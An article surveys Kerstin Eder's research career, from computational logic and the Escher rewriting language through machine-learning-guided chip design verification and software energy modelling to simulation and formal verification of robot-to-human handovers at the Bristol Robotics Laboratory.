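# Kerstin Eder: from hardware design verification to the Trustworthy Systems Laboratory at Bristol

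## Education in computational logic, and what verification means

Kerstin Eder is Professor of Computer Science in the University of Bristol's School of Computer Science, according to the staff page *Professor Kerstin Eder*. Eder works on verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Eder began with computer chips and later worked on robots as well. The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory's *Contact us* page lists Eder as head of the laboratory, and on the university's research portal Eder describes leading the theme "Verification and Validation for Safety in Robots" at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The slides *Introduction to the Design Verification Unit* (2025) list Eder as lecturer and director of a course on finding errors in circuit designs before manufacture.

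Eder studied logic before working on chips. Eder's three student theses deal with planning, knowledge bases and a programming language, and none of their titles mentions hardware.

### Verification, validation and two ways of checking

In the lecture *Introduction to Design Verification*, Eder defines design verification as the process by which engineers gain confidence that a design is correct with respect to its requirements and specification. Eder compares this process to a statistical test of the hypothesis that the design has no bugs. A false alarm is easy to identify, but missing a real bug is serious because a company may then unknowingly ship a faulty chip.

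Verification confirms that a system turns inputs into the outputs its specification requires, whereas validation confirms that this behaviour does what people intended in the system's target environment. A brake controller could meet its specification in full and still fail validation because the specification's writer considered only dry roads. Eder warns that people sometimes say "validation" when they mean verification. Hardware engineers reserve the word "test" for checking that the factory built the chip correctly.

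The two main ways to verify a design before it is built are formal verification and simulation. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), by Webster, Western and colleagues including Eder, describes formal verification as a set of mathematical techniques for proving properties of a model. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, the engineer describes the system as a finite state machine, which is a list of the states the system can be in and the moves between them, and writes the desired property in a temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program then explores every state that the model can reach. If the property fails, the program outputs a counterexample, the sequence of states that led to the violation. In simulation, engineers run a detailed model of the design on chosen inputs and check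 the responses, so they learn only about the cases they ran.

A 32-bit adder takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has 64 input wires and 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. In the lecture *Functional Formal Verification*, Eder compares that figure with the simulation of a typical processor, in which 200 Linux machines get through about 70 billion cycles in a week. At that rate, trying every input to the adder would take about five million years. An adder is much quicker to simulate than a processor, but even a thousand times faster, the job would take about five thousand years.

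A proof avoids testing every input by using the structure of the circuit. The simplest 32-bit adder is a chain of 32 identical stages, each of which adds two bits and the carry from its neighbour. One stage has three inputs and therefore eight cases. If engineers check those eight and show that a correct carry into a stage always gives a correct carry out, they have proved the adder correct for all 2^64 inputs. Engineers can also compare two versions of a circuit by feeding both outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ, and using a tool to check whether any input could produce a 1. If the tool proves that none can, the two versions give the same output for every input.

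Sampling becomes riskier when a circuit has memory, because a bug may need a particular history as well as a particular input. In *Fundamentals of Simulation-based Verification*, Eder works through the example of a buffer with seven slots. A "clean" command should mark every slot as empty. But if a new item arrives in the same cycle as the command, when the buffer holds exactly six items, the faulty logic stores the new item in the seventh slot and leaves it marked as valid. The error doesn't show on the outputs until at least six more items have been sent and the buffer's pointers reach the stale slot. Someone then has to notice a symptom, such as the buffer reporting that it is full too soon. Eder considers it unlikely that an engineer would think of this scenario unprompted. A model checker given the property that every slot is empty after a clean would return the failing sequence as a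 counterexample, without anyone having to think of it first.

One reason engineers still use simulation is the size of designs. A processor with 20,000 storage elements and 500 inputs has 2^20,500 combinations of state and input, and according to Eder, engineers reserve formal proof for selected parts of a design, such as bus protocols and interrupt controllers. A proof also depends on the assumptions that engineers make about the circuit's surroundings. In Eder's experience, the most common mistake in formal proof is to restrict the inputs so tightly that the property becomes trivially true. A simulator can also include detail that a formal model leaves out. For robots, Webster and colleagues point to physical dynamics, which are hard to capture in a formal model. Eder's lecture ends with the rule that no single method is adequate for a whole design.

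### Zwickau, Dresden and Bristol

On an older page, *Homepage of Kerstin I. Eder*, from when Eder was a Reader (a senior British academic rank just below professor), Eder writes of coming from Zwickau and Dresden in Germany and of living in Bristol since the summer of 1995. Eder's first degree from the University of Bristol came earlier, a Master of Science awarded in 1994 for the thesis *Meta-Programming for Knowledge Base Systems*. The university's record lists no subject for the degree. Meta-programming means writing programs that take other programs as their data, as a compiler does. A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a computer can draw conclusions.

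*An Abstract Machine for Reasoning about Situations, Actions, and Causality* (Eder, Hölldobler and Thielscher, 1996) lists among its references Eder's Diplomarbeit, the thesis for a German Diplom. Eder wrote it, under the title "A resource-oriented deductive approach towards hierarchical planning", in the computer science faculty of the Technische Universität Dresden. It is dated May 1995, a year after Eder's Bristol MSc and shortly before the move to Bristol. Eder completed a doctorate at Bristol in 1998 with the thesis *EMA: Implementing the Rewriting Computational Model of Escher*. The supervisor was John Lloyd, who had introduced the Escher language a few years earlier.

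### Escher and computing by rewriting

Escher combines functional and logic programming. In a functional language such as Haskell, the programmer defines functions and the computer works out their values. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer states relations and asks which values satisfy them. Both styles are declarative, meaning the program describes what is true of the answer and leaves much of the procedure to the machine. In *Debugging for a Declarative Programming Language*, Lloyd wanted to bring the best ideas of both into one practical language. Escher first had its own notation, but by the time of Lloyd's *Programming in an Integrated Functional and Logic Language* (1999) it used Haskell's syntax, and Lloyd presented it as an extension of Haskell.

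Most logic languages compute by searching for a proof. Escher computes by rewriting, which is closer to simplifying an expression in school algebra. A program consists of equations, and the computer uses each one from left to right: it finds a part of the current expression that matches the left side of an equation and puts the right side in its place. When no part matches any more, whatever remains is the answer. Two equations are enough to define the joining of two lists, where `[u | x]` stands for a list with first item `u` and remainder `x`:

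```
Concat([], y)      => y
Concat([u | x], y) => [u | Concat(x, y)]
```

Lloyd illustrates the process with days of the week. With numbers in their place, joining a list of two items to a list of one takes the same three steps:

```
Concat([1, 2], [3])
[1 | Concat([2], [3])]
[1, 2 | Concat([], [3])]
[1, 2, 3]
```

The first two steps use the second equation, which moves one number at a time to the front. The last step uses the first equation, because the left-hand list is now empty.

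The same mechanism handles logic-style queries. To find which two lists join to make `[1, 2]`, Escher rewrites the query into a single formula that connects all three possibilities with "or". Prolog would produce them one at a time and backtrack after each, as Ng (2015) explains in *An Implementation of Escher*. If there is no solution, the Escher expression reduces to `False`.

Rewriting also makes errors easier to locate, which brings Lloyd's work close to verification. Every line of a computation should equal the first line under the programmer's intended meaning. If the final answer is wrong, a debugger can therefore show the programmer the middle line, ask whether it still equals the first, discard the half without the error, and repeat. A computation of 1,000 lines needs at most ten such questions. In Lloyd's demonstration, a program that should list the primes up to 5 returns `[2,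 4]`, and four yes-or-no answers lead to the statement in which two branches had been swapped. The method depends on the programmer's answers, and Lloyd acknowledged that a line in the middle of a real computation may be too large for anyone to judge.

An ordinary processor can't execute equations directly, so they are usually run through an abstract machine. Diehl, Hartel and Sestoft (2000) explain in *Abstract machines for programming language implementation* that it is a machine because it executes programs step by step, and abstract because it omits many details of real hardware. It typically has a store for the program, a stack and registers for its current state, and a counter that points to the next instruction. Its instructions are designed for a particular language. A compiler translates source code into these instructions, and a second, smaller program executes them on the actual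 computer. The Java Virtual Machine is the best-known example, and most Prolog systems descend from the Warren Abstract Machine of 1983. Besides portability, this approach makes it easier to prove that a compiler generates correct code.

Eder's doctoral thesis was on implementing Escher's rewriting model. An implementation must find the next part of an expression to rewrite, match it against the equations, keep different variables with the same name separate, and avoid copying large expressions needlessly. Making it fast is also difficult. Escher's equations can match on functions, while Haskell's can match only on data, and Escher can rewrite inside the definition of a function. Ng, who later wrote an interpreter for the language, notes that these features rule out some of the standard techniques for compiling Haskell efficiently. Ng still called efficiency a non-trivial issue in 2015, seventeen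 years after Eder's thesis.

### A machine for making plans

Eder's 1996 paper with Steffen Hölldobler of Dresden and Michael Thielscher, then at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, grew out of the Dresden thesis. It concerns planning, the problem of finding a sequence of available actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Describing this in logic raises the frame problem, because the description must also imply what each action leaves unchanged. For example, an unplugged television stays unplugged when a person walks into the room. Writing an axiom for every fact that every action leaves unchanged soon becomes unmanageable.

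Earlier work by Hölldobler and others had treated facts as resources, which an action uses up and produces. Facts that an action does not touch then stay where they are, and no axiom has to mention them. Eder and colleagues extended the idea by making the actions resources too. In their notation an action has a collection of conditions C and a collection of effects E. If some effects of a first action supply conditions of a second, the two merge into one action with

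- conditions C₁ ∪ (C₂ − E₁), what the first needs plus whatever the second needs and the first does not supply;
- effects E₂ ∪ (E₁ − C₂), what the second produces plus whatever the first produced and the second did not use.

(The collections are multisets, in which an item may occur more than once.)

Their example is an agent, Gisela, who comes home and wants to watch television. Gisela starts at the door. The action "enter" moves Gisela from the door to the living room, and "turn on TV" requires Gisela to be in the living room and results in the television being on. Merging the starting fact with each action in turn gives the plan. But "turn on TV" may be too coarse for Gisela to carry out, particularly if Gisela is a robot. The three authors therefore replace it with a membrane, a closed compartment that holds the fact that the television is unplugged and three simpler actions: go to the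 television, plug it in and switch it on. These merge inside the compartment into one compound action, which passes through an "airlock" to the level above. The compound action turns the television on and also has two effects that the coarse version left out, which are that Gisela is next to the television and the television is plugged in.

The membranes and airlocks come from the Chemical Abstract Machine, which Gérard Berry and Gérard Boudol devised as a model of parallel computing. Its data float like molecules in a solution and react whenever a rule applies. Eder and colleagues chose it over the Warren Abstract Machine because the order of facts in a situation does not matter, and the molecules in a solution are also unordered. A program has to match collections of facts regardless of order, and interleaving this with Prolog's usual search causes considerable difficulties. Their modified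 machine, the PCHAM, gives each condition a positive charge and each effect a negative one. When two molecules react, matching charges cancel, which reproduces the merging rule. The main addition is that charges may contain logical variables, so a general action can react with a specific fact.

The paper has two theorems. The first states that a planning problem has a solution exactly when the three authors' logic program can derive it. The second states that whenever the logic program derives a plan, the PCHAM can reach a matching final state by rewriting. The second theorem covers only the direction from program to machine, and the paper refers to Eder's Diplomarbeit for the details of its proof. The paper reports no timings or other measurements. The authors saw the design as a way to plan efficiently and in parallel, since several pairs of molecules could react at once, but only one pair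 reacts at a time in their worked sequences, and they did not demonstrate a gain in speed.

Eder summarises this background on the staff page as computational logic, "especially formal verification, declarative programming languages and their implementation", together with abstract machines, compilation techniques and meta-programming. The list comes directly after a description of current research on specification, verification and analysis. Eder does not explain there how each skill carries over, but some of the links are fairly clear. A model checker takes another design as data, translates it into a state machine and uses logic to check the result. Planning is closely related, because a planner searches for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, much as a model checker searches for one that breaks a rule. Eder has since supervised a thesis on the verification and validation of planning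 domain models, which describe the actions and effects that a planner relies on.

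## Checking chip designs and their energy use with industry

Correcting a mistake in a finished chip often means manufacturing the chip again, so chip companies put a large share of their effort into finding errors beforehand. Bennett and Eder (2025), in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, cite estimates that verification takes up to 70% of a project's development time. The 604 participants in a 2026 survey by Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, put it at roughly half. Even so, only 5% of respondents working on chips in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported that the first manufactured version was fit for production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

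### How a coverage-driven testbench works

Engineers simulate a design inside a testbench, a program that supplies the design's inputs and checks its outputs. A test generator produces random inputs within constraints that keep them valid and make some kinds more likely than others. For a processor, an engineer might ask for many memory instructions that reuse the same few registers. A driver applies these inputs to the simulated design with the correct timing, and a checker compares the design's responses with the specification. A coverage collector records which parts of the design the test has exercised, or which situations on a list have occurred.

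Measuring which lines of the design's code have run is fairly easy, but it doesn't show whether the design works correctly when awkward conditions combine. Engineers therefore also write a functional coverage model, often by choosing a few attributes and listing every combination of their values. For the seven-slot buffer described earlier, the attributes could be the number of items in the buffer (0 to 7), whether a "clean" command arrives, and whether a new item arrives. That gives 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The bug occurs in one of them, when the buffer holds six items and both a clean command and a new item arrive. Until a test produces that combination, it appears in the coverage report as a hole.

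The engineer has to choose the right attributes, but doesn't have to think of that exact combination in advance. The checker also matters, because the buffer's error shows only later and a test that ended too soon would cover the combination without revealing the bug.

After each batch of tests, an engineer usually reads the coverage report, works out why some combinations are missing, changes the constraints and runs more tests. This feedback is the slow part, because in a modern processor it can be very hard to tell which sequence of instructions would produce a particular situation deep inside the chip. In their 2006 paper *Towards Automating Simulation-Based Design Verification Using ILP*, Eder, Flach and Hsueh tried to automate this feedback. They estimated that random tests reach up to 90% of the listed situations, and that a team can then spend as much as 90% of its time on the remaining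 10%. Eder later used the same kind of testbench for robots.

### Learning rules from earlier tests

The three Bristol researchers used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples and background knowledge. The rules have the same form as Prolog programs, so the method was close to Eder's training in computational logic. Engineers can also read these rules more easily than the results of most other kinds of machine learning.

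They tested the idea on a version of the DLX processor with four execution units, which handle arithmetic, multiplication and division, memory access, and branches. If an instruction needs a result that isn't ready, it waits in a reservation station in front of its unit. A reorder buffer with five entries makes instructions finish in the right order. The coverage model recorded which unit had a waiting instruction, which of the instruction's two source registers lacked its value, and which buffer entry would supply that value. This gave 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 combinations, of which the design allowed 20.

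The researchers began with 500 random tests. Only 57 reached any of the 20 combinations, and together those tests covered 15 of the combinations. A translator turned each test into logical facts about the order of its instructions and the registers they used. The background knowledge consisted of 161 relations, such as one instruction reading the register that the previous instruction had written. The learning program, Progol, then looked for rules that described the successful tests. For one combination, a rule required an arithmetic instruction whose first source register was the destination of the instruction immediately before it. When the test generator followed the rules for that combination, 13% of its tests reached it, compared with 1.6% of the random tests.

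Progol found rules for 12 of the 15 covered combinations. The other three had only one successful test each, too few to generalise from. For seven of the 12, the rules raised the success rate more than eightfold, but for two they lowered it. In those two cases Progol had only two or three examples, and the tests had reached the same combination in completely different ways.

The five uncovered combinations had no successful tests, so the researchers learned from tests of similar combinations. They dropped one or two of the three attributes and gathered the tests that matched the rest. To find tests for a particular entry in the reorder buffer, for example, they could learn from tests that involved the same unit and register but a different entry. They then combined the resulting rules into new constraints. For the hardest combination, dropping two attributes raised the success rate from 0.06%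 to 1.86%.

With this method, the researchers reached all 20 combinations after 608 simulations, including the 500 run before learning began. Dropping only one attribute took 867 simulations, and random testing took 3,914. But the processor was small, and the researchers still combined the rules by hand. Starting the learning after 400 tests instead of 500 also made progress much slower, though still faster than random testing. They planned a larger trial on a realistic processor.

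### Choosing which tests to run

Later work at Bristol moved to a commercial chip design, a radar signal processing unit that the chipmaker Infineon makes for driver-assistance systems (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022, *Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification*). Verifying the unit had required about two million random tests, averaging two hours each. They kept roughly 1,000 machines busy for six months, and engineers spent several more months writing constraints to fill the remaining gaps in test coverage.

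Simulating a test for this unit takes much more computing time than generating one. The researchers therefore generated a large pool of random tests and used machine learning to choose which ones to simulate. They compared two ways of choosing. In coverage-directed selection, a decision tree learns from earlier results which test settings are likely to reach a group of situations that is not yet fully covered. Novelty-driven selection doesn't use coverage. It selects the tests that differ most from those already run, on the assumption that unusual inputs will exercise new parts of the design. In the best hybrid, the researchers shortlisted tests with the decision tree, then chose the most novel ones.

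The researchers tried these methods on a database of about 86,000 tests whose coverage they already knew, so they could look up each result without simulating again. The coverage model had about 6,000 points. To cover 99% of them, the methods needed the following numbers of tests:

| Method | Tests needed | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 44,200 | – |
| Coverage-directed selection | 41,458 | 6% |
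| Novelty-driven selection | 37,227 | 16% |
| Hybrid | 36,223 | 18% |

Most of the saving came from novelty, and the authors acknowledged that the hybrid was not a significant improvement on novelty alone. They estimated that an 18% saving would spare a full project about 360,000 tests and a month and a half of simulation. But by their figures of two hours per test and 1,000 machines, that many tests would take about one month. The estimate also assumes that the saving would be the same in practice. The database included about 3,000 tests already known to give full coverage between them, or roughly one test in 29. Such tests would be much rarer among two million random ones, so the saving could be quite different.

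In *Using Neural Networks for Novelty-based Test Selection to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure*, Zheng, Eder and Blackmore (2022) measured the novelty of tests for the same radar unit in other ways. One used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on the tests they had already simulated. If it reconstructed a new test badly, that test was probably unlike the earlier ones, so they simulated it sooner.

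Another network predicted how unusual a test's coverage would be. In its training data, each simulated test got points for every situation it reached, with more points for rarer situations. A situation that *h* tests reached was worth 1/(*h*√*h*) points, so a situation that only one test reached was worth 1 point, while one that 100 tests reached was worth 0.001.

At 99% coverage, the second network saved an average of 48% of the tests and the autoencoder 44%. At 99.5%, the autoencoder did better, saving 41% against 38%. The baseline was demanding because it was the 50th-best of 5,000 random selection runs. The networks needed little extra computing. Reaching full coverage added an average of 19 to 33 hours, about as long as simulating 10 to 17 tests. Infineon funded the work as part of a PhD project.

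These networks used only a test's fixed settings, not the order in which data arrived. *Detecting Stimuli with Novel Temporal Patterns to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure* (2024) describes selectors for a bus bridge, a circuit that connects two communication channels. The selectors examine three successive transactions at a time. The bridge processes up to three at once, so a fault could depend on how they follow one another.

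The savings from different papers are hard to compare. On the same radar unit, novelty saved 16% in one paper and more than 40% in another, but the researchers used different coverage models and prepared the data differently. Bennett and Eder reviewed more than two decades of research and found this problem throughout the field. They concluded that industry still relied mainly on random tests directed by experts. Companies had trouble comparing the techniques, deciding where to use them and finding people with the right expertise. Bennett and Eder recommended open datasets and common benchmarks so researchers could test their methods on the same designs.

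Companies have since taken up AI more widely, though mostly for separate tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. Some newer systems use language models to read a coverage report and write the next tests. Eder, Flach and Hsueh tried to automate this feedback in 2006. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), one such system can reach full coverage on simpler designs but has much more difficulty with complex ones.

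Eder also works on this problem through the APRIL AI Hub, a publicly funded British research centre for AI in electronics that opened in February 2024. Bristol lists the project as running from 2024 to 2029. One of the hub's five research areas, or "pillars", is testing and verification, where researchers use machine learning to guide test generation, fill coverage holes and avoid redundant simulations. The hub's *Research* page names Eder as an advisor to this pillar and Máire O'Neill of Queen's University Belfast as its lead. A March 2026 booklet (APRIL AI Hub, 2026) lists Eder and Danial Chitnis of Edinburgh under the pillar and O'Neill among the advisors. According to the booklet, each pillar has two leads, so Eder's role may have changed.

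### Teaching verification with companies

Eder's Design Verification course covers coverage-driven simulation and formal verification, and students use the same kinds of tools as engineers in industry. Hupcey (2012), in *DAC 2012 Video*, introduced an interview in which Eder described how companies hired students from the course as soon as they graduated. Hupcey wrote on the blog of Cadence, which sells chip-design and verification software and benefits when more engineers can use it. But Hupcey also reported that a chip company in California had cancelled a meeting because two of its main verification engineers had just left for another firm, which suggests that demand for verification engineers was strong.

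In 2006 Eder worked with a group of local chip-design companies to start the MSc in Advanced Microelectronic Systems Engineering, and directed it until 2010. According to Eder, Bristol has been the lead university for advanced verification methods in the Cadence Academic Network since 2007. More recently, the university, the engineering company Tessolve and the industry body TechWorks organised a meeting on AI in design verification. The speakers included engineers from Cadence, Tessolve and Analog Devices, according to the APRIL AI Hub (2025).

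### From checking behaviour to predicting energy use

From October 2010 to September 2011, Eder worked on secondment with engineers at Xmos, a Bristol company that designs processors for embedded devices. The Royal Academy of Engineering sponsored the secondment and also gave Eder an "Excellence in Engineering" prize. Eder studied ways to reduce power use at every level from the silicon to the software. This led to a series of workshops on energy-aware computing, which Eder started with the Bristol computer scientist David May in early 2011. The first workshop took place on 25 May. According to the University of Bristol's *Energy Aware COmputing (EACO)* page, the organisers wanted to identify difficult problems that could become joint research projects. The first participants included an engineer from the chip company ST-Ericsson.

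In the slides *Energy-Aware System Design*, Eder argued that engineers had left saving energy mainly to hardware designers, although software offered the greatest savings. For example, a processor may be able to sleep when it has nothing to do, but a program that constantly checks for new input will keep it awake. Eder described software engineers as often "blissfully unaware" of such effects.

Georgiou, Kerrison and colleagues point out in *Energy Transparency for Deeply Embedded Programs* (2016) that measuring a program's energy use can require special equipment and changes to the power supply, and that measurements alone can't show how much energy an individual loop uses. Eder and other researchers wanted programmers to see this information while still writing the code, an aim they called energy transparency.

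This was the purpose of ENTRA, an EU project that ran from October 2012 to December 2015. The IMDEA Software Institute (2012) in Madrid, one of the partners, gave the project's budget as 2.1 million euros. Roskilde University in Denmark led the project, Xmos supplied the processor, and Bristol was responsible for modelling energy use.

Eder, Gallagher and colleagues (2016), in *ENTRA*, describe how the researchers first measured the power that the processor drew while it repeated each instruction with random data. Some instructions can't be repeated in this way, so the researchers estimated their cost from similar ones. They then calculated a program's energy use as

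```
E = Pb × Nidle × T
    + sum of (M × Pi × O + Pb) × Ni × T
```

The first line is the energy the processor uses while idle, which is its base power `Pb` multiplied by the number of idle clock cycles `Nidle` and the length of a cycle `T`. The second line adds the energy for each type of instruction. `Pi` is the instruction's power, `Ni` is how many times it runs, and `O` accounts for the overhead of switching between different instructions. `M` depends on how many threads, or parallel strands of the program, are active.

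The remaining problem is to find how many times each instruction will run, which usually depends on the input. Static analysis works this out from the code without running the program. The ENTRA researchers translated programs into Horn clauses, the kind of logical rule that Prolog uses, from which a tool derived equations for the energy used by each part of the program.

Liqat, Georgiou and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Parametric Energy Consumption Functions at Different Software Levels*, applied this method to a program that calculates the factorial of *N*. The program multiplies *N* by the factorial of *N* − 1 and continues down to the simplest case. Each extra step costs 24.26 nanojoules (billionths of a joule), and there is a fixed cost of 18.43:

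```
E(0) = 18.43
E(N) = E(N − 1) + 24.26
so E(N) = 24.26 × N + 18.43
```

For *N* = 8, the formula predicts about 212 nanojoules. The researchers measured 227 on the real processor, so the prediction was about 6% too low. Across four small numerical programs, the average error was 3.9%.

Analysing machine instructions produced no useful formulas for five other programs, which used arrays and similar data structures. Compiling a program into machine instructions removes much of the information about how its data is organised. Liqat and colleagues therefore also analysed an earlier form of the code, which the compiler uses internally, and assigned the measured energy use to that. They could then analyse all nine programs, with an average error of 6.4%.

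These formulas give estimates, not guaranteed upper limits. An instruction's energy use depends on the data it processes, and the ENTRA researchers found differences of 5% to 25%. Because their measurements were averages over random data, a program could in principle use more energy than predicted, which matters for a device with a strict energy limit. The Xmos processor was also unusually easy to model because it has no caches (small, fast memories that make timing less predictable) and its instructions take a known time. In another ENTRA experiment, the error was typically under 10% on the Xmos processor and under 20% on an ARM processor.

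Xmos added optimisations inspired by the research to its compiler, and power fell by about 25% in case studies. In an experiment with Android games, researchers built a different energy model from measurements of running code and found that ten of several hundred blocks of code used more than half the energy. Eder and colleagues report that rewriting those blocks saved between 6% and 50% of the energy, depending on how someone used the game.

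## Carrying verification over to robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory

The Bristol Robotics Laboratory brings together staff from the University of Bristol and the University of the West of England. In the slides *Theorem Proving and Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder says the laboratory's verification theme aims to develop methods for designing autonomous systems that are "verifiably trustworthy".

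In November 2011 Eder applied to the Institute for Advanced Studies for a series of workshops on safe and trustworthy assistive robots, and the institute funded three. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) then funded two research projects. One was the five-year Robust Integrated Verification of Autonomous Systems (RIVERAS). Eder says the researchers wanted specifications flexible enough to capture the uncertainty a robot must handle, and ways to verify control algorithms that adapt.

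The other project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, ran from 2013 to 2016, according to a project list from the University of Liverpool. It brought together the laboratory, its two parent universities, the universities of Liverpool and Hertfordshire, and several industrial partners. The Autonomy and Verification Network, a research group that took part, says the project aimed to combine formal verification, simulation and user evaluation to check the safety of robots that interact with people. On her homepage, Eder mentions a £1.2 million project to make robots more trustworthy, apparently this one.

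Dejanira Araiza-Illan, a researcher at Bristol, was the first author of the project's main papers on testing. Tony Pipe, of the University of the West of England, co-wrote them with Eder. Matt Webster and Michael Fisher of Liverpool worked with the Bristol group on a later study that added formal verification and physical experiments.

### Why robots are harder to test than chips

Robots are like chips in that many parts are active at once. A robot's control software consists of separate programs that read sensors, plan movements and make decisions while exchanging messages. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) tried the chip industry's methods on robots because of this similarity.

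But a robot's surroundings are much less predictable. A person may speak too early, look away or lose interest, and a test has to include such behaviour at plausible moments. The simulated person must also react to the robot, because nobody can take an object that the robot hasn't yet offered. A handover can also fail physically, if the object slips or the person pulls too gently.

Manufacturers have usually kept industrial robots safe by separating them from people or limiting their speed and force. Separation isn't possible when a robot has to hand something to a person, so its software has to be right as well. Robot programmers also lacked the tools that chip designers had. They mostly write in Python and C++, for which the Bristol researchers found no practical verification tool.

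### Testing a handover in simulation

The researchers chose a task in which BERT2, a humanoid torso with arms, helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for an object, and the robot picks it up and holds it out. When the person signals that they are ready, the robot uses three sensors to check whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it, and is pulling on it. The robot should let go only if all three readings are positive.

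The 2015 study used the same four-part testbench as chip verification, but the driver moved a simulated head and hand. The software under test was the robot's real control code, about 200 statements of Python, running in a physics simulator. Five assertion monitors checked its behaviour. One started when all three readings were positive and reported a pass if the robot released the object within three seconds. Another measured the distance to the person's hand whenever the code closed the gripper, and reported a failure if it was under 5 centimetres.

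The researchers generated tests in three ways. First, they strung together the person's possible actions at random. Second, they added a constraint that activated the robot at the start. Third, they described the handover as six linked state machines with clocks and used a model checker, UPPAAL, to check whether the machines could reach a particular situation, such as a successful release. UPPAAL returned a sequence of steps that led there. The researchers deleted the robot's steps to leave a script for the simulated person, then filled in details such as the angle of the head at random.

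The number of tests that completed a check of each assertion was as follows:

| Assertion | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release the object if the sensors are positive | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep hold of it if any sensor is negative | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| Decide within a time limit | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| Always time out, release or refuse | 98 | 98 | 4 |
| Keep the gripper open if a hand is too close | 46 | 93 | 4 |

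None of the completed checks failed. The code that releases the object didn't run in any of the 200 random or constrained tests, because a successful handover requires the right actions in the right order. Four model-based tests were enough to check every assertion, though the researchers first had to build the model.

The random tests were still useful. In a few of them, the person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before a monitor could reach a verdict. The model-based tests never produced this situation because they followed the expected procedure. Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded that engineers should use both kinds of test, since random tests can expose cases nobody has thought of.

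### Using software agents to generate tests

Model checking requires someone who can write the desired situations in temporal logic, and the model must stay small enough to search. The researchers therefore tried belief-desire-intention agents, programs that imitate practical reasoning. An agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and plans that it carries out when its beliefs and goals match the plans' conditions. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) used one agent for the person and another for the robot's code.

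Another agent controls the test by giving the others beliefs. If it gives the "person" the belief that a second table leg is needed, the person's plan is to ask the robot for one. The request becomes a new belief for the "robot", whose plan is to fetch the leg. The researchers recorded the sequence and used the person's part to test the real code. They found this easier than writing logical formulas.

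Their new task involved up to four table legs, and the simulated sensors could now make mistakes. The controlling agent had 38 beliefs to choose from, so there were 2^38 possible sets, or about 275 billion. Most were useless because the person's actions didn't lead to a handover. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) compared choosing the sets by hand, at random and with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

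The learning program added beliefs one at a time and ran the agents. It received a reward of 100 if the run used as many of the agents' plans as possible, and a penalty of 100 if it used too few. After each step it updated a score, Q, for adding belief *b* after plan *p*:

```
new Q(p, b) = (1 − α) × old Q(p, b) + α × (r + γ × best next Q)
```

Here *r* is the reward and "best next Q" is the highest score available at the following step. γ, set to 0.1, controls how much that future score counts. The learning rate α controls how much one result can change the old score. Beliefs with high scores became more likely to be chosen in later runs.

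The scores settled after about 300 runs, which took three hours. But this doesn't prove that the program had found the best beliefs. The researchers reduced α by a tenth after every run, so the scores would eventually have stopped changing anyway.

The results on two of the assertions were:

| Source of the tests | Tests | Tests that checked a release | Tests with an unsafe gripper closure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
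| Agents, beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 | 12 |
| Agents, beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 | 10 |
| Agents, reinforcement learning | 134 | 24 | 11 |
| Random actions without agents | 100 | 1 | 20 |

All three agent methods reached the highest possible code coverage, and reinforcement learning did so with little manual work. Araiza-Illan and colleagues judged it clearly better than existing approaches in coverage, variety and automation, but it had no such advantage in finding faults. Only the tests with beliefs chosen by hand revealed a case in which the robot released a leg too late. The random actions had the poorest coverage but produced the highest number of unsafe gripper closures. That fault occurs early in the handover, when the robot grasps a leg, so a test can expose it without completing the handover. To fix it, the researchers proposed tracking the person's hand and stopping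 the gripper when the hand came too close.

*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) then compared agents with the earlier model-checking method on two tasks. One was the table assembly, and the other had a home-care robot bring food, clear the table and check the fridge and taps while a small dog wandered around the flat. The agents achieved similar or better coverage on both tasks and were better at finding violations of the requirements.

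### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

All these tests took place in simulation, so their results could be wrong if the simulator didn't match the real robot. In a 2020 study in the *International Journal of Robotics Research*, Webster and colleagues addressed this problem with corroborative verification and validation, in which they checked the same requirement by formal verification, simulation and physical experiment. When the results differed, they looked for an error in the models, the wording of the requirement or the tools, corrected it and checked again.

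They applied this to the success rate of a single handover. A factory might need 95% of attempts to succeed, while 60% could be enough for a research prototype. The three methods first gave very different answers:

- The formal model gave a success rate of almost 100%. It assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time and let the robot keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so one mistake hardly mattered.
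- In simulation, 80 of 100 attempts succeeded. The robot often dropped the object, a failure that the formal model left out.
- In the laboratory, ten volunteers made ten attempts each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, missed the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times.

The simulated robot dropped objects too often, so the researchers corrected properties such as weight and the limits on joint movement. They also adjusted the simulated sensors and the person's pull to match the failures in the laboratory. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of attempts succeeded. In one simulation, the control code crashed because the program that plans the arm's movements didn't respond in time. If this happens once in 500 attempts, there is about an 82% chance that it won't occur in 100 laboratory trials.

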